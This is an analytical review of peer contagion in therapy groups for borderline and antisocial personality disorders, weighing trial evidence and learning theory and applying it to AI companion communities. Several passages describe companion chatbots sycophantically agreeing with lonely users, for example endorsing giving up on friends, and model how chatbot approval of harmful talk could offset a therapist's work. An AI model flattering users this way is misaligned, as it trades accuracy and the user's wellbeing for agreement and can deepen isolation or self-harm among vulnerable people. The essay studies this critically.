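# Peer contagion in group therapy for personality disorders and what it predicts for AI companion communities

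## Group therapy, personality disorders and AI companion communities

In group therapy, one or more therapists give psychological treatment to several patients at the same time. Patients learn from one another as well as from the therapist, and clinicians have long worried about what they pick up from each other. A patient who can learn a calmer way of handling an argument from another patient might also learn self-harm or rule-breaking. Researchers call this peer contagion, which is mutual influence among peers that increases behaviour or emotion harmful to them. Peer contagion within a treatment is one form of iatrogenic effect, or harm that the treatment itself causes.

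AI companion communities now raise a similar worry. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not a company sold it as one. An AI companion community is a place where people who use these chatbots talk to each other, on a forum, chat server or social media. Some members arrive lonely or distressed and discuss it with others who feel the same, and no clinician supervises. Someone who knows the therapy literature has reason to expect similar problems there.

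The best-known evidence that groups can harm their members comes from programmes that brought antisocial adolescents together, and researchers dispute how much harm those programmes did. Clinicians can diagnose antisocial personality disorder only in adults, so applying these findings to personality disorders is already an extrapolation, and applying them to AI companion communities is a further one.

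### The two disorders

A personality disorder is a lasting pattern of difficulty with self and relationships that causes distress or impairment. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM) of the American Psychiatric Association lists ten of them. Estimates of how many people have one vary widely: *Design of a multicentered randomized controlled trial*, which sets out a Dutch-style schema therapy trial,

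 gives a range of 3% to 15% of the general population. Two of the ten matter here, and the DSM places both in its "dramatic" cluster.

Borderline personality disorder (BPD) involves unstable emotions, relationships and self-image. It often also involves self-harm, which means deliberate self-injury or self-poisoning, whatever the intent. Clinicians diagnose BPD when a person meets at least five of nine criteria. *Beyond the Pill Bottle* lists all nine, which include efforts to avoid abandonment, impulsivity, chronic emptiness, anger, and recurrent suicidal or self-harming behaviour. Because any five are enough, two patients can qualify with only one criterion in common, and a patient can qualify without ever having self-harmed.

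*Self-harm in the context of borderline personality disorder* (Reichl and Kaess, 2021) puts the prevalence of borderline personality disorder (BPD) at around 1.5% of adults and 3% of adolescents. It reports that 90% of adults with BPD have injured themselves without suicidal intent, compared with about 6% of adults in general. Among adolescents, the figures are 95% and 17%. At least three quarters of people with BPD attempt suicide. In a group of eight adults with BPD, we would expect about seven to have injured themselves before they met, so an episode of self-harm during treatment is weak evidence of contagion.

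The DSM describes antisocial personality disorder (ASPD) as "a pervasive pattern of disregard for and violation of the rights of others" (quoted in *Clinicians' Assessment of Antisocial Personality Disorder (ASPD)*). According to *Clinical characteristics of adults with alcohol dependence syndrome*, the patient must be at least 18 and must have had conduct disorder, the childhood diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking, before the age of 15. Yakeley and Williams (2014), in *Antisocial personality disorder: new directions*, cite British studies that found ASPD in 2% to 3% of the general population, and others that found it in up to 80% of prisoners. At least half of people with ASPD also have an anxiety disorder.

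The age rule matters because many teenagers who behave antisocially stop. According to *Good character*, conduct disorder that is confined to adolescence is more than twice as common as the form that persists through life, although the two look much alike during the teenage years. Most antisocial 15-year-olds in a group will therefore not grow into adults with ASPD. Clinicians do diagnose BPD in young people, however. *Research Review*, a survey of work on early detection, reports BPD in about 11% of young psychiatric outpatients and up to half of young inpatients.

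Psychiatrists disagree about both labels. Critics of the ASPD criteria object that they mostly describe crime and bad behaviour and capture little of the underlying personality. Peter Tyrer and like-minded researchers want to drop BPD because, they argue, personality traits are stable while its symptoms come and go. The World Health Organization's current classification, ICD-11, keeps only a "borderline pattern" that clinicians can add as a descriptor. *The Fate of Borderline Pathology in Dimensional Classification Systems* reports that Tyrer's group regards even this as a political compromise.

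### Why clinicians treat them in groups

Services for personality disorders use group therapy partly to save money. One therapist can see eight people in the time that individual therapy would give to one or two, and many of these services have long waiting lists. *Health service costs and clinical gains of psychotherapy for personality disorders* describes group therapy as a central component of day-hospital programmes, partly because it saves therapists' time. Those programmes often mix patients with different personality disorders, which makes them workable in thinly populated areas where no service could fill a group with one diagnosis.

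There is also a clinical argument for groups. Personality disorders affect how people relate to others, so patients in a group can experience these difficulties and work on them at the same time. *The influence of depressive symptoms*, a study of short-term group schema therapy, presents this only as "conceivable". For ASPD, Yakeley and Williams, who treat violent men in mentalization-based groups, add that a group is less arousing than individual therapy, which helps people who have trouble controlling impulses and strong feelings. Members also get more practice at working out what others are thinking and feeling, and they see others model better behaviour.

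That last benefit depends on patients influencing each other, and a treatment that relies on them copying each other's good habits has no obvious way to stop them copying the bad ones. Yakeley and Williams describe an early stage of group therapy for ASPD when this worry seems reasonable. New members tend to show little interest in each other, and then drift into talk about a society in which people always take advantage of others. The talk may bond them, but it also lets them avoid anything more painful, and the therapists have to work to draw the conversation back.

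The amount of group work varies by treatment. Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a structured treatment for BPD and self-harm, combines individual therapy with a skills group. *Acceptance, Safety, and Effect Sizes in Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy* describes a full course as weekly sessions of each for a year. For ASPD, the group is often the main treatment. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service, says in *Quality statement 3* that services in England should offer people with ASPD group-based cognitive and behavioural therapies. It also tells staff to hold regular one-to-one meetings with each patient.

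NICE based that recommendation on extrapolation. It had fairly good evidence that such groups moderately help offenders, many of whom have ASPD, and concluded that the groups would probably help people with ASPD. There was little direct evidence. A Cochrane review that Yakeley and Williams summarise found 11 randomised trials with 471 participants who had ASPD. Only two of those trials recruited people with ASPD alone, and few reported on adverse effects. The evidence of harm is also indirect, since it comes largely from teenagers.

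### What has to be true for a group to have done harm

If a patient joins a group and gets worse, the other members may have taught or encouraged something harmful, which would be peer contagion. The therapist may have handled the sessions badly, which would be an iatrogenic effect without contagion. Or the patient might have got worse anyway, as people with severe and fluctuating conditions often do. Only a comparison with similar patients who were not in the group can distinguish harm caused by the group from decline that would have happened anyway, and even a good comparison will not by itself show that the other patients were the cause.

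If members of an AI companion community encourage each other to self-harm, that is peer contagion, but it is not iatrogenic, because no one is providing treatment. This affects what the community should be compared with. Therapists need to compare a therapy group with individual treatment or a place on the waiting list. For a companion community, the alternative might be a different forum or an evening alone with the chatbot.

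Findings on antisocial teenagers may not apply to adults with ASPD, because adolescents may be unusually open to peer influence. Applying them to adults with BPD also changes the behaviour in question, from breaking rules to self-harm. Companion communities differ further because they lack a therapist, a timetable and a fixed membership. Some of these differences could plausibly raise the risk, since nobody is responsible for interrupting. Others could lower it, since members can leave a conversation they dislike and most will never meet. The fact that both settings bring distressed people together is not enough to determine whether the overall risk is higher or lower.

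### Three channels of influence in a companion community

On a typical companion forum, members post excerpts from their chats, compare products, ask for advice and console each other when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot they were fond of. Between visits, they go back to talking with their own companions. Influence can reach a member by more than one route.

A forum member might post that they are thinking of giving up on human friends, and other members might applaud and a few decide to do the same. This is peer contagion in the clinical sense, because the people involved are peers, the influence can run both ways, and the result may hurt them. Findings from therapy groups apply most directly to this member-to-member influence, as do the mechanisms by which group members reward and repeat each other's talk.

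The same member might instead raise the idea in private with a companion, which agrees that friends are more trouble than they are worth. The influence then runs from chatbot to member with no peer involved, and the member may never have opened the forum. The chatbot adjusts its replies to the user, so the two adapt to each other somewhat, but it has no friendships to lose and cannot be harmed alongside the user as another patient could. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, belongs to this channel.

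In the remaining channel, one member influences others through a persona chatbot, which is a chatbot that a user has given a character and often shares for others to talk to. For example, someone in the community might create a character who is contemptuous of ordinary friendship, and hundreds of people might chat with it. The creator has then influenced people they have never spoken to and may not know exist. This is closer to publishing a story than to sitting in a group, except that the chatbot replies and adapts to each user. It falls outside peer contagion in the clinical sense because the influence is one-way and a machine produces the words. But a person shaped the character, and an account that covered only forum posts or only the chatbot company's choices would miss that person's influence.

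Finding that members got worse after they joined a community would not show which of these causes was responsible. All three might be, or none, if people join when they are already getting worse.

### How many people use companions

Companion use is common, especially among the young. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and Gault (2026) reported the results in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Of the respondents, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to the chatbot, the chatbot affected their social lives, or something else explained both. Around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person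 friendship. Feelings about the companions varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles who did.

Nearly two thirds of US teenagers and preteens use AI chatbots, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). They use them for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. The two-thirds figure covers all kinds of chatbots, so it is less informative about companionship than Gallup's figure.

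*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adult internet users qualified as "AI companion users." Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, drew on a matched sample of 4,031 adults, 1,000 of whom qualified and completed the full questionnaire in May. The definition was broad, covering anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Of those who qualified, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves, but only 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of all adult internet users. Just under a third considered their chatbot a friend. Most were not using a dedicated companion product: 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around persona chatbots.

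None of these figures measures community membership. People can confide in a chatbot for years without reading any posts about it, or follow a companion forum only out of curiosity. Gallup found that young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, so the two habits may overlap somewhat. The finding does not show that those friends used AI companions or ever discussed them.

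The figures also don't show how many users have a personality disorder. BPD affects perhaps 1% to 3% of adults. Even if every adult with BPD used a companion, they would make up at most about a ninth of the 27% whom the Elon survey counted as users. Their share of companion communities could be higher, since people choose to join, but most members have no known diagnosis of a personality disorder. Most patients in therapy groups for personality disorders are not known to use an AI companion.

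## How members of a group can reinforce each other's harmful behaviour

Most explanations of peer contagion start from learning theory. People tend to repeat behaviour that gets them something they want, a process psychologists call reinforcement. In a group, much of what people want comes from the other members, such as laughter, sympathy, attention or respect. If members respond this way mainly when someone talks about breaking rules or getting worse, that kind of talk should become more common, even if nobody intends it to.

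### What members reward, and what should grow

In deviancy training, peers reward each other's talk of rule-breaking with laughter, attention or approval, which encourages more of it. The psychologist Thomas Dishion, who developed the idea, gave an example in a publication of the US National Academies. A child talks about something deviant, a peer laughs, the child escalates the story and the peer encourages that too. Because the laughter rewards the talk, the talk should increase before the rule-breaking does. Moore, Tam and Allen explain in *When Being Bad Feels Good* (2024) that smiles and laughter also make the acts themselves seem normal, which should lead to more of them.

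In *Deviancy training in male adolescent friendships*, Dishion and his colleagues studied whether friends reinforce each other's rule-breaking talk and whether this predicts later delinquency. They filmed 186 boys aged 13 or 14 talking with a friend, and noted whether the friend laughed or paused. In pairs where both boys had been arrested, rule-breaking talk and laughter each prompted more of the other. In all the other pairs, including those where only one boy had been arrested, the boys laughed in response to ordinary talk. Boys whose conversations followed the deviancy training pattern reported larger increases in delinquency over the next two years, even after accounting for their earlier delinquency. Having one boy with an arrest apparently did not change what a pair laughed at, so a group's mix of members may matter a good deal.

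Adults can also reinforce harmful behaviour. Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, describes an after-school programme in which her team saw more of this behaviour during less structured activities. Extra adult supervision did not counteract the peers' influence. Some group leaders, including the most effective ones, responded warmly when students spoke up for deviant behaviour. Where leaders did this, students in the programme were more likely than students outside it to think that their peers found illegal, violent and risky behaviour common and acceptable. Supervision may therefore help only if the adults avoid rewarding students' support for deviant behaviour.

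In co-rumination, friends repeatedly dwell on problems and bad feelings together. One describes a misery, the other offers sympathy, and both feel closer. This reward should lead them to talk about distress more, and to feel more of it. Havewala, Bowker and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Influence during Adolescence*, describe co-rumination as a possible route by which depression spreads between friends, because the talk may strengthen negative beliefs in both. Good friends and good therapy groups also offer sympathy, which can make co-rumination hard to distinguish from ordinary support. The differences are how long it goes on and whether the conversation ever turns to anything else.

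Co-rumination may require a close relationship. Giletta, Scholte and colleagues (2012), in *Friendship Context Matters*, surveyed 704 Italian adolescents twice, six months apart. Alcohol misuse spread through whole friendship networks, among both boys and girls, even between pairs in which only one considered the other a friend. Depressive symptoms spread only between girls who were very best friends. If that holds elsewhere, co-rumination should be unlikely in a large forum of near strangers, although two members who message each other every night could still fall into it.

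Troubled friends do not always make each other worse. Havewala and colleagues followed 385 adolescents for two years. By the end, those whose best friend broke rules or behaved aggressively showed more of that behaviour themselves, but those whose best friend was anxious or depressed showed less of it.

Members can also learn from rewards that others receive. According to social learning theory, as summarised in *The Role of Classmates' Modeling and Reinforcement*, adolescents copy behaviour that they see turn out well for their peers. In a group, onlookers see an admired member get attention and imitate that member in the hope of getting some too. The admired member's behaviour should therefore become more common, whether it is harmful, such as self-harm, or helpful, such as arriving on time.

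Cohen and Prinstein (2006), in *Peer Contagion of Aggression and Health Risk Behavior Among Adolescent Males*, tested peer contagion with 43 boys aged 16 or 17. Each boy believed he was in an online chat room with three schoolmates, but a computer program produced their answers. The "schoolmates" favoured aggressive or risky choices in a series of imagined situations. They gave the same answers to every boy, but Cohen and Prinstein randomly assigned whether they seemed popular or unpopular. Boys who met the popular peers went along with them more, held to those choices more in private after they thought they had logged off, and were more likely to cast the deciding vote to exclude someone from the chat. Because the peers were assigned at random, the boys' own choice of peers cannot explain the difference. However, the experiment was short, and all the boys were White, of average popularity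 and from a single school.

Norms can make harmful behaviour seem ordinary even when no admired member models it and nobody applauds it. The reward for fitting in, which is acceptance or at least not standing out, comes from the whole group. In the experiment in *Determinants of Rule‐Breaking in Adolescence*, the share of adolescents who broke a rule rose from 17.6% to 67.2% among the younger ones and from 30.3% to 79.0% among the older ones when they saw that most of their peers were breaking it. Some broke or kept the rule whatever others did, but many broke it only once enough peers had, such as 30 or 50 out of 100.

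Thresholds can make a small change in membership greatly affect how many people break a rule. In a group of ten, three people who break a rule regardless of the others are enough to bring in someone with a threshold of 30%, who joins once three in ten have. A fourth rule-breaker, and then a fifth, may bring in people who would never have gone first. If only two people break the rule at the start, the person with the 30% threshold doesn't join and the behaviour doesn't spread. On a forum, members have to judge how common a behaviour is from what others post. People who self-harm have more reason to post about it than people who don't, so members could easily overestimate how common it is.

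The last mechanism is competition over who is most ill. Members might gain attention, or recognition as a genuine case, by being the most unwell. If so, symptoms should get worse, or members should at least present them as worse, and anyone who recovered would lose standing. There is little evidence for this. *Gender dysphoria in adolescence* summarises work by Warin on adolescents with anorexia, in which the group excluded patients who followed their treatment. This suggests that a group can punish recovery, but it does not show that the patients were competing to be the most ill, and they were not in treatment groups for personality disorders.

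### The matching principle

Learning theory also offers a rule for how much a behaviour should grow. Richard Herrnstein proposed in 1961 that when someone can choose between two behaviours, each one's share of the total tends to match its share of the rewards. Simon and Baum (2017), in *Allocation of speech in conversation*, write it as:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are how often the person does each thing, and R₁ and R₂ are how often each one brings a reward.

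In an invented example, a group member gets 30 approving responses to harmful talk and 10 to other talk over a month. Harmful talk received 30 of the 40 approvals, so the rule predicts that it will make up 75% of what the member says. A therapist then stops 15 of the approvals for harmful talk and prompts 15 more for other talk. Harmful talk now gets 15 approvals and other talk gets 25, so the predicted share of harmful talk falls to 37.5%. Only stopping the 15 approvals would have reduced the share to 60%, and only prompting the 15 new ones would have reduced it to about 55%. In this example, adding approval for other talk therefore works slightly better than removing the same amount of approval for harmful talk.

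If the therapist never stepped in and the member also talked to a chatbot that gave 20 approvals to harmful talk, the count would be 50 against 10, and the share would rise from 75% to 83%. With both the therapist and the chatbot, the count would be 35 against 25, or 58%, so the chatbot would undo more than half of the therapist's effect. The result depends on what the chatbot approves of. A sycophantic chatbot that approved equally of everything this member said would add about 15 approvals to harmful talk and 5 to the rest, leaving the share at 75%.

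People and animals rarely match this exactly, so researchers use a more general version:

log(B₁/B₂) = s × log(R₁/R₂) + log b

Here s measures how sensitive the person is to differences in reward, and b measures any bias, unrelated to the rewards, towards one behaviour. When s and b are both 1, this is Herrnstein's rule. In experiments s is usually about 0.8, so people spread their behaviour more evenly than Herrnstein's rule predicts. At that value, the 75% in the example becomes 71%, the therapist's 37.5% becomes 40%, and the chatbot's 83% becomes 78%. A bias towards ordinary talk would lower all three.

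The example also assumes that all approvals count equally. Approval from an admired member may well count for much more than approval from a stranger, and nobody knows how a chatbot's approval compares with either. The example adds approvals from the group and the chatbot into one total, although a member might learn to talk one way in private and another in the group. It also measures only the share of a member's talk that is harmful, but a member who talks twice as much, with the same 75% harmful, produces twice as much harmful talk.

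The example's main assumption is that talk predicts action. Some evidence from antisocial adolescents supports this. Besides the two-year follow-up of the filmed boys, *When interventions harm* reports that deviancy training between adolescent friends predicts later substance use, violence and problems in adulthood. Self-harm may depend less on an audience, because it can be rewarding in itself. In *Why alternative teenagers self-harm*, Young, Sproeber and colleagues (2014) asked German school students who had injured themselves why they did it. Those who identified as Goth, Emo or Punk did it mainly to regulate their emotions and communicate distress, and only a minority did it to feel more part of a group. If self-injury brings someone relief, it could continue after everyone has stopped approving of it.

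### Does conversation follow the rule?

The best direct evidence comes from *Bias and Undermatching in Delinquent Boys' Verbal Behavior* (McDowell and Caron, 2010), which studied the conversations of 81 boys aged 13 or 14 who were at risk of delinquency. The generalized matching equation described their talk very well. The boys had a strong bias towards ordinary talk, and a friend's approval of rule-breaking worked against that bias. The bias was weaker in the more deviant boys.

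Simon and Baum point out a problem with reading this as cause and effect. Nobody controlled how the friends responded, so the boys' talk might have shaped the approval, and the figures can match even if approval has no effect. For example, if a friend laughs at one remark in five, whatever the subject, a boy who makes 60 rule-breaking remarks and 40 ordinary ones will get 12 laughs for the first kind and 8 for the second. Rule-breaking then makes up 60% of his remarks and gets 60% of the laughs, a perfect match even though the laughter hasn't changed what he says.

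Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance who approves and when, but experiments that did this had conflicting results. They mostly measured whom people talked to rather than what they talked about. In the first, from 1974, people came to divide their talk between two partners roughly according to how often each agreed with them, but there were only five participants. *An Application of the Matching Law to Social Dynamics*, by Borrero, Crisolo and colleagues, also found this matching, but more of it in the first five minutes of a discussion than in the last five. That is the reverse of the 1974 pattern, and odd if people were gradually learning from the approval. Simon and Baum's own experiment, with nine German speakers, found no systematic effect of approval. Participants talked more to whichever partner talked less.

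The percentages in the example are therefore best read as showing the direction of the effect. A group that approves mostly of harmful talk will probably hear more of it, but the evidence does not support predicting that a particular member's share will be 75%, or that a chatbot will add eight percentage points.

### Similar people, or people who became similar

A group may have many members who self-harm because people who already self-harmed joined it, not because members changed each other. Similarity that arises this way is called a selection effect.

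In a second invented example, a town has 10,000 people, and 500 of them belong to a forum. Of the members, 200 (40%) self-harm, compared with 950 (10%) of the 9,500 people outside the forum. This difference could arise even if everyone who self-harms started before the forum existed and nobody has influenced anybody. People who self-harm would only have to be about five times as likely to join, since about 17% of them did, compared with 3.4% of everyone else.

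Young and colleagues found that 45.5% of students who identified at least mildly as Goth, Emo or Punk had injured themselves without suicidal intent, compared with 18.8% of other students. Only 33 of the 452 students were in the first group, so the 45.5% is about 15 people. The researchers suggest that teenagers who already self-harm might be drawn to these subcultures, or that teenagers in them might copy friends or famous figures who self-harm. Bullying might also explain part of the gap. The students were surveyed only once, and any of these explanations could produce the same percentages.

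Observational studies can separate selection from influence only by following people over time. In the invented town, researchers could compare the 300 members who did not self-harm when they joined with 300 similar people outside the forum. If 15 people in each group start to self-harm within a year, the forum has added nothing. If 45 members start and only 15 outsiders do, the difference arose after the members joined. The researchers would also need to track members who leave. If people tend to leave when they recover, the share of remaining members who self-harm will rise even though nobody has got worse.

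Even when studies follow friends over time, Cohen and Prinstein note, something unmeasured, such as a violent neighbourhood or a bad school, could make the friends worse at the same time. *Transmission of Mental Disorders in Adolescent Peer Networks* used Finnish records on more than 700,000 pupils to address some of these problems. Pupils who had schoolmates with a diagnosed mental disorder were more likely to be diagnosed later, especially in the first year, and the risk was higher if they had several such schoolmates. Differences between areas and parents' own disorders did not explain the higher risk. Most pupils don't choose their schoolmates as they choose their friends, so selection is less of a concern. But a pupil who sees a classmate get help might also be quicker to ask for it, which would raise diagnoses without making anyone more ill.

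According to *The Short-Term Dynamics of Peers and Delinquent Behavior*, criminologists long disagreed about whether delinquents choose each other as friends or friends teach each other delinquency. Most researchers now accept that both happen. But friends' influence can be small even in a group where one would expect it to be large. Brewer, Saunders and colleagues (2020), in *Antisocial cognition as a mediator of the peer influence effect*, followed 683 adolescents with serious antisocial behaviour for 18 months. Those with more delinquent friends became slightly more accepting of fights and conflict with peers, and those who were more accepting went on to behave slightly worse. The overall effect of delinquent friends on later behaviour was too small to distinguish from zero.

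### Would borderline personality disorder make people more susceptible?

There are good theoretical reasons to think that people with BPD are more susceptible to peer influence. They are often highly sensitive to rejection, so approval might be worth more to them and disapproval might hurt more, which would mean a higher s in the matching equation. Many also have an unstable sense of identity. A group that offers an identity, such as the person who self-harms or the patient nobody can help, might have more influence over someone who has no settled one. This would strengthen the effects of norms and competition as well as direct approval.

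The same features could also have the opposite effect. Someone who expects rejection may quarrel with the group or leave it before picking up its habits. Someone who badly wants approval should also respond to approval from a therapist or a recovering patient. Greater susceptibility would then make a badly run group more harmful and a well-run one more helpful. Since most adults with BPD have already injured themselves, any influence would mostly affect how often and how seriously they do it.

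The closest evidence concerns young people whom researchers did not select for BPD. In Cohen and Prinstein's chat room, boys with little social anxiety went along only with popular peers, while socially anxious boys also went along with unpopular ones. In their review, *Peer Contagion in Child and Adolescent Social and Emotional Development*, Dishion and Tipsord (2011) conclude that a history of rejection by peers makes young people more vulnerable to peer influence. Both findings fit the hypothesis about rejection, but neither fear of being judged nor a history of rejection is the same as BPD. The findings also don't address unstable identity.

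In McDowell and Caron's study, however, the more deviant the boys were, the less closely their talk followed their friends' approval. McDowell and Caron suggest that such boys may value approval less. If the same were true of adults with antisocial personality disorder, other group members' approval would do less to make them worse, and a therapist's approval would do less to help them.

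## Trials of treatment groups for antisocial young people

Much of the belief that groups make antisocial teenagers worse goes back to *When interventions harm*, a 1999 paper by Thomas Dishion, the criminologist Joan McCord and the psychologist François Poulin. They drew on two experiments, the Adolescent Transitions Program and the much older Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, and concluded that grouping high-risk young people could increase their problem behaviour and, judging by the older study, damage their adult lives. *Group interventions for troubled adolescents*, a 1999 press release from the American Psychological Association, reported their advice against putting young high-risk adolescents into groups, although they thought groups might work better for younger children.

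Many clinicians agreed. *Intervention Groups for Adolescents With Conduct Problems* (Mager, Milich and colleagues, 2005) quotes Alan Kazdin, a leading researcher on conduct disorder, who in 2000 called group therapy for children with behaviour disorders "an absolute no-no". Others re-examined the same experiments and found much weaker evidence than his remark suggests.

The participants were children and teenagers, many of whom misbehaved or seemed likely to. None of the studies tested a treatment for personality disorder.

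### The Adolescent Transitions Program

Dishion's team designed this 12-week programme to stop problem behaviour from getting worse in early adolescence. They recruited 119 young people, about 12 years old on average, who were high-risk according to their parents' answers to ten screening questions. The team randomly assigned each family to a group for parents, a group for the young people, both, or the videotapes and written materials alone. They later worried that the materials might be an effective treatment on their own, so they added a non-randomised comparison group of untreated families.

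Early on, families who attended groups had fewer hostile exchanges, and the teenagers behaved somewhat better at school. But teenagers in a teen group, with or without a parent group, reported more smoking than those in the comparison families, and a year later their teachers began to report worse behaviour. *3-Year Iatrogenic Effects Associated With Aggregating High-Risk Adolescents* (Poulin, Dishion and Burraston, 2001) combined the two arms that had teen groups and found that both problems had grown over three years.

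| Time | Smoking, as teenagers reported it | Problem behaviour, as teachers reported it |
|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | Higher in both arms with teen groups | No harmful effect |
| 1 year | Higher in the parent-and-teen arm, but not reliably in the teen-only arm | Worse in the teen-only arm, marginally worse in the parent-and-teen arm |
| 2 years (arms combined) | Marginally higher | Marginally worse |
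| 3 years (arms combined) | Higher | Marginally worse |

"Marginally" here means that if the groups had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance between 5% and 10% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

Poulin and colleagues also checked whether the harm depended on age, gender or initial delinquency, and found that teenagers with little initial delinquency were especially affected. This can be reconciled with the 1999 paper's claim that high-risk young people were more vulnerable than low-risk ones if the two claims refer to different comparisons. Everyone in the programme had screened as high-risk, including the teenagers who had not yet done much. Those teenagers may have had the most left to learn from the others. Since the researchers tried several such comparisons, the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

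In *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth* (2005), Weiss, Caron and colleagues reviewed the evidence for harm study by study. They pointed out that several of the programme's results were only marginal. Dishion's team had also formed the hypothesis of harm after seeing the data, then tested it on the same data. A trial with many outcomes will usually produce a few bad ones by chance, and an explanation fitted to them afterwards will look better supported than it is. Parents reported no significant change in their children's problem behaviour in any arm.

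Another problem with the smoking results is that breath tests did not confirm them. The team measured carbon monoxide in the teenagers' breath, which does not depend on what they choose to admit. The differences were in the same direction as in the teenagers' own reports, but they were not significant. Weiss and colleagues treat the breath test as the better measure. However, carbon monoxide leaves the body within about a day, so the test can easily miss a 12-year-old who smokes now and then. The breath results are therefore only weak evidence that smoking did not increase.

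Weiss and colleagues were also puzzled that the parent-only arm did very little, since training parents in this way usually helps. They wondered whether there was a problem with the comparison families. If the materials had helped those families, or the untreated ones had been better off to begin with, a treatment with no effect could look harmful. But that should have made the parent-only arm look harmful too, and the teenagers in it smoked no more than those in the comparison families. The pattern across the arms suggests that the teen groups caused harm, but the trial was too small and its results too inconsistent to establish this.

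### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, started this study in 1935 to find out whether a steady adult friend could keep a boy out of trouble. His staff selected 650 boys aged 5 to 13 in two working-class Massachusetts cities and included "average" boys as well as "difficult" ones, so that taking part would not mark a boy as a delinquent. They matched the boys in pairs on traits such as age, social background and temperament, and one boy in each pair received the treatment.

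Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, say that the staff tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would be treated. By Gottfredson's reading, the staff randomised only 12 pairs individually. They sorted nearly all the rest into about 45 sets, usually of eight or nine pairs, and made one random choice per set to decide which boy in every pair would be treated. Eight pairs were not randomised, because treatment had started before the staff found a match. If she is right, the study made about 57 random assignments instead of 325, so the groups were less likely to be balanced.

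The treatment lasted five and a half years on average. Counsellors visited each boy's home about twice a month, advised his parents, took him on trips and arranged tutoring or medical care. Almost half of these boys also went to summer camp. The boys in the other group received none of these services.

In 1942, wartime shortages forced the staff to cut the study to 253 pairs. They dropped treated boys who seemed to need little help, along with their matches, and kept every boy they considered difficult. The remaining treated boys may therefore have been slightly more troubled than their matches. Gottfredson notes that the controls scored better on 19 of 20 background measures after the cut, although the differences were all small and not statistically significant.

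The first two follow-ups, in 1948 and 1956, found no difference in criminal behaviour, according to Northeastern University, where the study's current director works. McCord traced the men again in 1975 and 1976, about 30 years after the programme ended, and found records for 95% of them. Two thirds of the treated men who answered her questionnaire said the programme had helped them, but the records did not support this. Equal numbers of treated and untreated men had been convicted of a crime. In each group, 9.5% had died and 8.3% had been in a mental hospital for something other than alcoholism. About as many treated men (7%) as untreated men (8%) had received treatment for alcoholism.

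The treated men did worse than the controls on several measures. Among men with a criminal record, 78% of those treated had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the controls. Among men who had died, those treated had died six years earlier on average, and among men who had been in mental hospitals, those treated had more serious diagnoses. In the questionnaires, treated men reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness, and 29% had white-collar or professional jobs, compared with 43% of the controls. However, fewer than half the men in each group supplied this information, and McCord found no difference on many other measures, such as satisfaction with life.

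She first suggested explanations that did not blame other boys. The counsellors' values might have clashed with those the boys grew up with, the boys might have come to depend on help, the programme might have raised hopes that adult life disappointed, or receiving help might have taught them to see themselves as needing it. When she tested these explanations against the questionnaires, she found some support only for the disappointed hopes. Treated men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages.

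Two decades later, McCord, working with Dishion, added peer influence to the explanation. Counsellors had mostly seen the boys one at a time, so if deviancy training (peers rewarding each other's talk of rule-breaking) had done the damage, it had most likely happened at summer camp, where the boys had long, loosely supervised periods to boast to each other. Boys who went to camp once turned out no worse than their matches, but those who went more than once were more likely than their matches to turn out badly, by a ratio of 10 to 1.

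Random assignment does not rule out selection as an explanation for that ratio, because after it was done, counsellors chose who went to camp and may have sent the boys who were already doing badly. Dishion, McCord and Poulin checked for this. Before the programme, staff had predicted delinquency for 41% of the boys who later went to camp and 33% of those who did not, which was not a significant difference. Weiss and colleagues reply that those predictions were based on each boy's family and home, and could not show how he was doing by the time his counsellor considered camp. Gottfredson adds that the check combined boys who went once with boys who went repeatedly, when only those who went repeatedly had done worse. She considers selection "equally plausible" as an explanation.

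The same difficulty affects the finding that boys who received the most attention fared worst, because counsellors probably gave more attention to boys in more trouble. Weiss and colleagues also note that the bad outcomes included schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which hearing other boys boast at camp is unlikely to cause. They find the timing odd too, because if the boys had trained each other in delinquency, the effect should have appeared in the earlier follow-ups, and treatment effects rarely get stronger over decades.

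They also argue that a summer camp is not a treatment, so any harm it did was not iatrogenic. This is correct by definition, but it matters little for companion communities, which are not treatments either. If the camps did harm the boys, the cause would have been peer contagion among young people with a lot of free time and few adults nearby. The evidence that the camps harmed them is weak because of how the boys came to attend.

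### What other trials found

Weiss and colleagues also examined further studies that other researchers had cited as evidence of harm. In one American experiment, a juvenile court randomly assigned young offenders to ordinary probation, a volunteer probation officer, volunteer tutoring or group counselling led by a volunteer. Group counselling did worse than ordinary probation on one of four measures, the number of contacts with the police. But volunteer probation and volunteer tutoring, which were both one-to-one, also did worse on one measure each. The volunteers had attended only two briefing meetings before they started, so the study probably shows that barely trained volunteers do not help young offenders, whether in groups or one-to-one.

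They reached a similar conclusion about Guided Group Interaction, in which an adult leads delinquents in open discussion and the group is supposed to reward conventional behaviour. A report for the National Academy of Sciences had said that it tended to increase delinquency, based on five evaluations. Only one of the five found better results for young people outside the groups, and in that study judges had sent boys with shorter records to probation and boys with longer records to the groups. In another, which was partly randomised, the young people in groups had fewer arrests.

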